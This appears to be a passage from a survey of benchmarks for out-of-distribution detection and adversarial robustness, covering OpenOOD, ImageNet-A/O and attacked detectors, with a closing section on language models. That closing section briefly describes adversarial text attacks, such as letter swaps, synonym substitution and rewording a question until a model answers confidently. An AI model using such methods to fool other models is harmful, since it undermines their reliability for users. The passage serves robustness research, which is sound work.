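The 2022 version put 35 methods into one code base and set up nine benchmarks. It was meant to bring together fields that had developed in isolation, including open set recognition, research on model uncertainty, and anomaly detection, but it left out adversarial robustness. The benchmark for anomaly detection had more than 5,000 photographs of industrial products, and some of the products were scratched or otherwise defective.

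In 2023, Zhang and colleagues enlarged the benchmark and made its rules stricter. Version 1.5 has these standard tests:

| Training data | Near-OOD test data | Far-OOD test data |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet, with 200 or 1,000 classes | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

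For the CIFAR classifiers, near-OOD pictures show objects much like those in the training data, and far-OOD pictures show digits, textures or scenes. ImageNet has so many classes that this distinction is hard to draw, so Zhang and colleagues grouped the datasets by how difficult they were for existing detectors. The main score is AUROC, averaged over each group. The benchmark covers 40 methods, and its organizers prioritize methods that have public code and come from leading conferences and journals.

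The stricter rules concern tuning. The developers of ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector had used pictures from the OOD dataset they were testing on to choose their detectors' settings. In version 1.5, the tuning pictures for CIFAR-10 come from 20 Tiny ImageNet classes that do not appear in the test. The results look very different from those in the original papers:

| Detector for CIFAR-10 | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
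|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| ODIN | 82.9% | 88.0% |
| Mahalanobis, one layer | 84.2% | 89.7% |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 60.4% | 73.9% |

Plain softmax confidence beat both detectors meant to improve on it. Lee and colleagues had reported 99.1% for their full method on SVHN. The networks and most of the test sets differ, but access to the test data probably explains part of the gap.

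OpenOOD comes closest to testing altered inputs in its "full-spectrum" benchmarks, where the ID test data also include damaged, restyled and newly collected pictures of ImageNet classes. The damaged pictures are a random sample of 10,000, spread over 15 kinds of damage at five levels of severity. Detectors perform much worse in this setting. But the damage does not depend on the detector, and the OOD pictures are the same as in the standard tests.

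Croce and colleagues standardized the attack used to test defenses, and Zhang and colleagues later standardized the data used to tune and test detectors. Developers could no longer choose these themselves, which made results within each field easier to trust. But a researcher who wanted to rank high on one leaderboard still had no reason to run the other field's test.

### ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O

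*Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) used the same technique to build two test sets of unaltered photographs that fool ImageNet classifiers. ImageNet-A contains photographs of known classes and tests classification, while ImageNet-O contains photographs of unknown classes and tests OOD detection.

ImageNet-A contains 7,500 photographs from 200 ImageNet classes, and people classify about 90% of them correctly. Its creators downloaded photographs from websites such as iNaturalist and Flickr, then deleted any that a ResNet-50 classified correctly or for which it gave the right class a confidence above 15%. They then limited how often the same misclassification could appear and picked clear pictures by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 passed the first filter, 1,452 remained after the limit on repeated misclassifications, and 80 were chosen for the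 dataset.

ImageNet-O consists of 2,000 pictures from the much larger ImageNet-22K collection, all outside the standard 1,000 ImageNet classes. They were selected by hand from pictures that a ResNet-50 had confidently assigned to one of those 1,000 classes.

ImageNet-A uses accuracy as its score, while ImageNet-O uses the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which measures how well a detector finds OOD pictures without raising false alarms. A detector that guesses at random gets an AUPR equal to the share of OOD pictures in the test, which is 16.7% (2,000 of 12,000).

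| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet-A | AUPR on ImageNet-O |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2.2% | 16.2% |
| ResNet-152, a deeper version | 6.1% | 18.0% |
| ResNet-152 with Res2Net blocks | 22.4% | 23.9% |
| DeiT-base, a vision transformer | 28.2% | 24.8% |

The ResNet-50's scores are low partly because the researchers chose pictures that fool this type of network. But the pictures also fooled networks that were not used to select them. Better architectures improved both scores, whereas adversarial training lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 2.2% to 1.7%. Adversarial robustness in the usual sense therefore did not help with these natural adversarial examples.

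In the terms of Gilmer and colleagues, the attacker moves first here, because Hendrycks and colleagues searched once for pictures that cause errors and published them as fixed files. Fixed files make the test as easy to run as any other OOD test, but the test cannot show how a new detector would fare against someone who searches for that detector's own mistakes. The pictures in ImageNet-O are also unperturbed, so the datasets leave out the case where the two fields overlap. The first version of OpenOOD included ImageNet-O among its ImageNet tests, but version 1.5 does not.

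### Why results on attacked detectors could not be ranked

Researchers who did attack OOD detectors had no common benchmark, so each group chose its own test. The following table lists six methods for CIFAR-10, with the budgets, test sets and AUROCs that Karunanayake and colleagues collected in their survey:

| Method | Budget | OOD test data | Pictures attacked | AUROC under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
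| ALOE | 1/255 per pixel value | SVHN, Textures, Places365, LSUN, iSUN | ID and OOD | 92.7% |
| ATOM | 8/255 per pixel value | SVHN, Textures, Places365, LSUN, iSUN | OOD | 88.9% |
| RATIO | 1.0 (Euclidean) | SVHN, LSUN, CIFAR-100, ImageNet | OOD | 84.3% |
| ATD | 8/255 per pixel value | MNIST, LSUN, Tiny ImageNet, Places365, iSUN, birds, flowers | ID and OOD | 69.3% |
| GOOD | 0.01 per pixel value | SVHN, CIFAR-100, LSUN classrooms | OOD | 68.6% |
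| ProoD | 0.01 per pixel value | SVHN, CIFAR-100, LSUN classrooms | OOD | 49.9% |

The AUROCs look comparable but are not. A budget of 0.01 is about 2.6/255, so it lies between those of ALOE and ATOM. The Euclidean budget has no place on that scale at all. If an attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by ε, the Euclidean size of the change is

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{3072} \approx 55.4\,\varepsilon.$$

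An attacker who changes every value in a 32×32 colour image by 8/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 1.74, which is more than the 1.0 that RATIO's test allows. But the attacker in RATIO's test can change a single value from 0 to 1, which none of the other tests allow. Neither attacker can do everything the other can, so a good result against one does not imply a good result against the other.

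The ranking of ALOE, ATOM and ATD depends heavily on the choice of test. In the last column, ALOE has the best result and ATD is well behind ATOM. When Azizmalayeri's group gave all three the same test, ATD came first, ALOE second and ATOM last, though the group had developed ATD itself.

Papers also differ in what they measure. Sehwag's group reported the attacker's success rate, 7.4%, instead of an AUROC. Another paper in the survey reports an AUROC of 81.6% for "robust" detection, but it tested pictures with added noise, blur and snow, not attacked ones. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* points out that the ATD paper gives no FPR95 and that earlier studies relied on a single type of PGD. Its own main comparison, however, averages six conditions, one of which has no attack. AutoAttack would instead count the worst result for each picture. An evaluator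 can do the same for a detector by keeping the highest score that any attack found for each OOD picture.

### Obstacles to a joint benchmark

Agreeing on a perturbation budget would be easier than building a standard attack for OOD detectors. AutoAttack works on every RobustBench entry because they all output class scores and fail by giving the wrong label. OOD detectors have less in common. Some compute their scores from softmax probabilities, while others use the distance to the nearest training images or correlations between features in the hidden layers. GradNorm computes its score from a gradient, so an attacker who follows the gradient of that score needs second derivatives. An evaluator has to write a new attack for each score and check that it works.

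Attacking each detector's own score also takes more computation. Krumpl and colleagues tested 1,176 combinations of detector and classifier on the same eight OOD datasets. If they had attacked each combination's own score, they would have needed a separate perturbed copy of all eight datasets for every combination, or 9,408 copies.

Some scores also give an attacker no useful gradient. ReAct, a detector in OpenOOD, caps unusually large activations in the network. Small changes to an activation above the cap don't affect the score, so its gradient is zero. RobustBench's rules would exclude ROSS, because its random noise makes the output vary, and probably PRO, because it runs a search on every picture. Evaluators can often replace a missing gradient with an approximation, but Croce and colleagues found this hard to standardize.

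A benchmark can compare many post-hoc detectors on the same network, but it can't do this for detectors that rely on adversarial training, the most successful defense. ALOE, ATOM and ATD also need outliers for training, though AROS does not. Version 1.5 supplies no training outliers for the full ImageNet benchmark, partly because no method that trains on outliers had succeeded there. Most of the robust detectors have results only for small images.

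Adversarial training tends to worsen the detection of ordinary OOD images, so a robust detector would also be at a disadvantage on OpenOOD, whose leaderboard does not measure adversarial robustness.

### Adding attacked pictures to OpenOOD

Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues tried to close part of this gap in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-Hoc OOD Detectors* (2024). They wrote that OpenOOD gives "a false sense" of covering the open world, and extended its code to include adversarial examples. They then tested 16 post-hoc detectors against four attacks: ordinary PGD, the single-step attack, DeepFool, and a masked PGD that changes one patch of the image with no limit on the size of the change.

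They also wanted to settle what robustness should mean for such a detector. They began with the definition of Chen and colleagues, in which a slightly perturbed dog remains in-distribution, and added a condition about the classifier. Grad-CAM, a standard tool, produces a heat map A(x) of the regions that mattered for the classifier's decision. For an adversarial example x′, Lorenz and colleagues require that

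$$A(x) \ne A(x').$$

The perturbed picture still shows a dog, but the classifier bases its answer on different regions. This criterion is shaky, because in the paper's own measurements DeepFool changed the label every time but left the heat maps of many pictures almost unchanged.

The definition also fits the test poorly, because Lorenz and colleagues classify the perturbed dog picture as in-distribution but count a detector as successful if it flags the picture. Chen and colleagues had seen detectors letting such pictures through as support for the same definition, whereas Lorenz and colleagues count it as a failure. Their standard suits unified robustness but not robust OOD detection.

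The next table compares some of their results with those of Zhang and colleagues, who tested the same detectors on ordinary OOD images. All values are AUROCs for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The last two columns show how well each detector distinguishes attacked ImageNet images from clean ones.

| Detector | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | PGD examples | DeepFool examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 76.0% | 85.2% | 4.1% | 60.8% |
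| ASH | 78.2% | 95.7% | 0.2% | 60.9% |
| Nearest neighbors | 71.1% | 90.2% | 55.7% | 58.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 55.4% | 74.3% | 99.95% | 49.2% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 77.0% | 86.4% | 95.2% | 65.1% |

ASH, which removes and rescales activations before computing its score, is the best of these detectors on ordinary OOD pictures and the worst on PGD examples. Its AUROC of 0.2% on PGD examples means it ranked nearly all of them as more typical of ImageNet than the clean pictures. PGD keeps raising the loss after the predicted label has changed, which tends to leave the classifier very confident in the wrong class. Reversing the score would catch these pictures but also make ASH accept ordinary OOD pictures and reject clean ID ones. DeepFool stops once the predicted label changes, so the classifier's confidence tends to be low, and detectors based on confidence do better.

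The Mahalanobis detector showed the opposite pattern. It caught PGD examples almost perfectly but barely beat chance on near-OOD images and did no better than chance on DeepFool examples. Lorenz and colleagues concluded that detectors do well on either attacked or natural inputs, "but rarely both". The relative Mahalanobis distance is a partial exception, although its AUROC fell to 51.0% against masked PGD.

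All four attacks target the classifier, not the detector. This made the experiment practical, because Lorenz and colleagues could attack each classifier once and test all 16 detectors on the same images. But it also makes even an AUROC of 99.95% weak evidence of security. The relative Mahalanobis distance detector, for example, had already failed on another network when Azizmalayeri's group attacked the detector directly.

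Lorenz and colleagues know this limitation and propose testing detectors at four levels:

1. Use strong attacks with settings that do not weaken them. The single-step attack is not enough.
2. Go beyond small networks trained on CIFAR-10, preferably to ImageNet.
3. Develop a countermeasure and explain how it is supposed to stop the attack.
4. Try to break the detector with adaptive attacks, including perturbed OOD inputs that it should reject.

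They ask developers of OOD detectors to reach at least level 1, and do not consider level 4 the ultimate goal. A security researcher would probably start with level 4, because the history of detectors for adversarial examples shows that a good result at level 1 can mean little. But level 1 needs only a fixed set of files, so a leaderboard could add it easily. Lorenz and colleagues hoped that their datasets would become part of a standard benchmark. Krumpl and colleagues used OpenOOD for their large comparison in January 2026, but still tested only unattacked OOD pictures.

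### Language models

Researchers who evaluate language models often use "out-of-distribution" more broadly. In *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) count adversarial text as one kind of OOD data. The other two are text from a new domain, such as tweets for a model trained on film reviews, and "debiased" text, which lacks accidental clues that a model may have learned from its training data. Most of these tests measure generalization, meaning whether the model still gives the right answer, rather than its ability to reject an input.

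Even so, researchers score the three kinds differently. For new domains and debiased text, they use a fixed dataset and the task's usual metric, such as accuracy. For adversarial text, they run an attack on each model and report how often it succeeds and how many queries it needs. If they save the texts from an attack on one model and test another model on them, they report accuracy again. The scoring depends on whether the test is a fixed dataset or a search for texts that fool the model, although the correct response is the same in each case.

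Attacks on text are also harder to standardize than attacks on pictures. An attacker might swap two letters, turning "place" into "plcae", replace a word with a synonym, or rephrase a whole sentence. No single number limits all these changes the way 8/255 limits changes to pixels, and some of them can alter the meaning, which would make the original label wrong. The search space is also large, because a vocabulary of K words allows K^T texts of T words. With a 30,000-word vocabulary, a 20-word review has about 10⁸⁹ possible replacements.

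Li and colleagues call for a benchmark that covers all three kinds of data, because a method that improves results on one kind can worsen them on another. *DecodingTrust*, a broad 2023 benchmark for GPT models by Boxin Wang and colleagues, covers both adversarial and OOD robustness but scores them separately. Its OOD tests include text in unusual styles and questions about events more recent than the training data. An attacker could reword a question about a recent event until the model answers it confidently instead of admitting that it does not know. The reworded question would be both adversarial and OOD, making it the closest counterpart in text to the perturbed house number.
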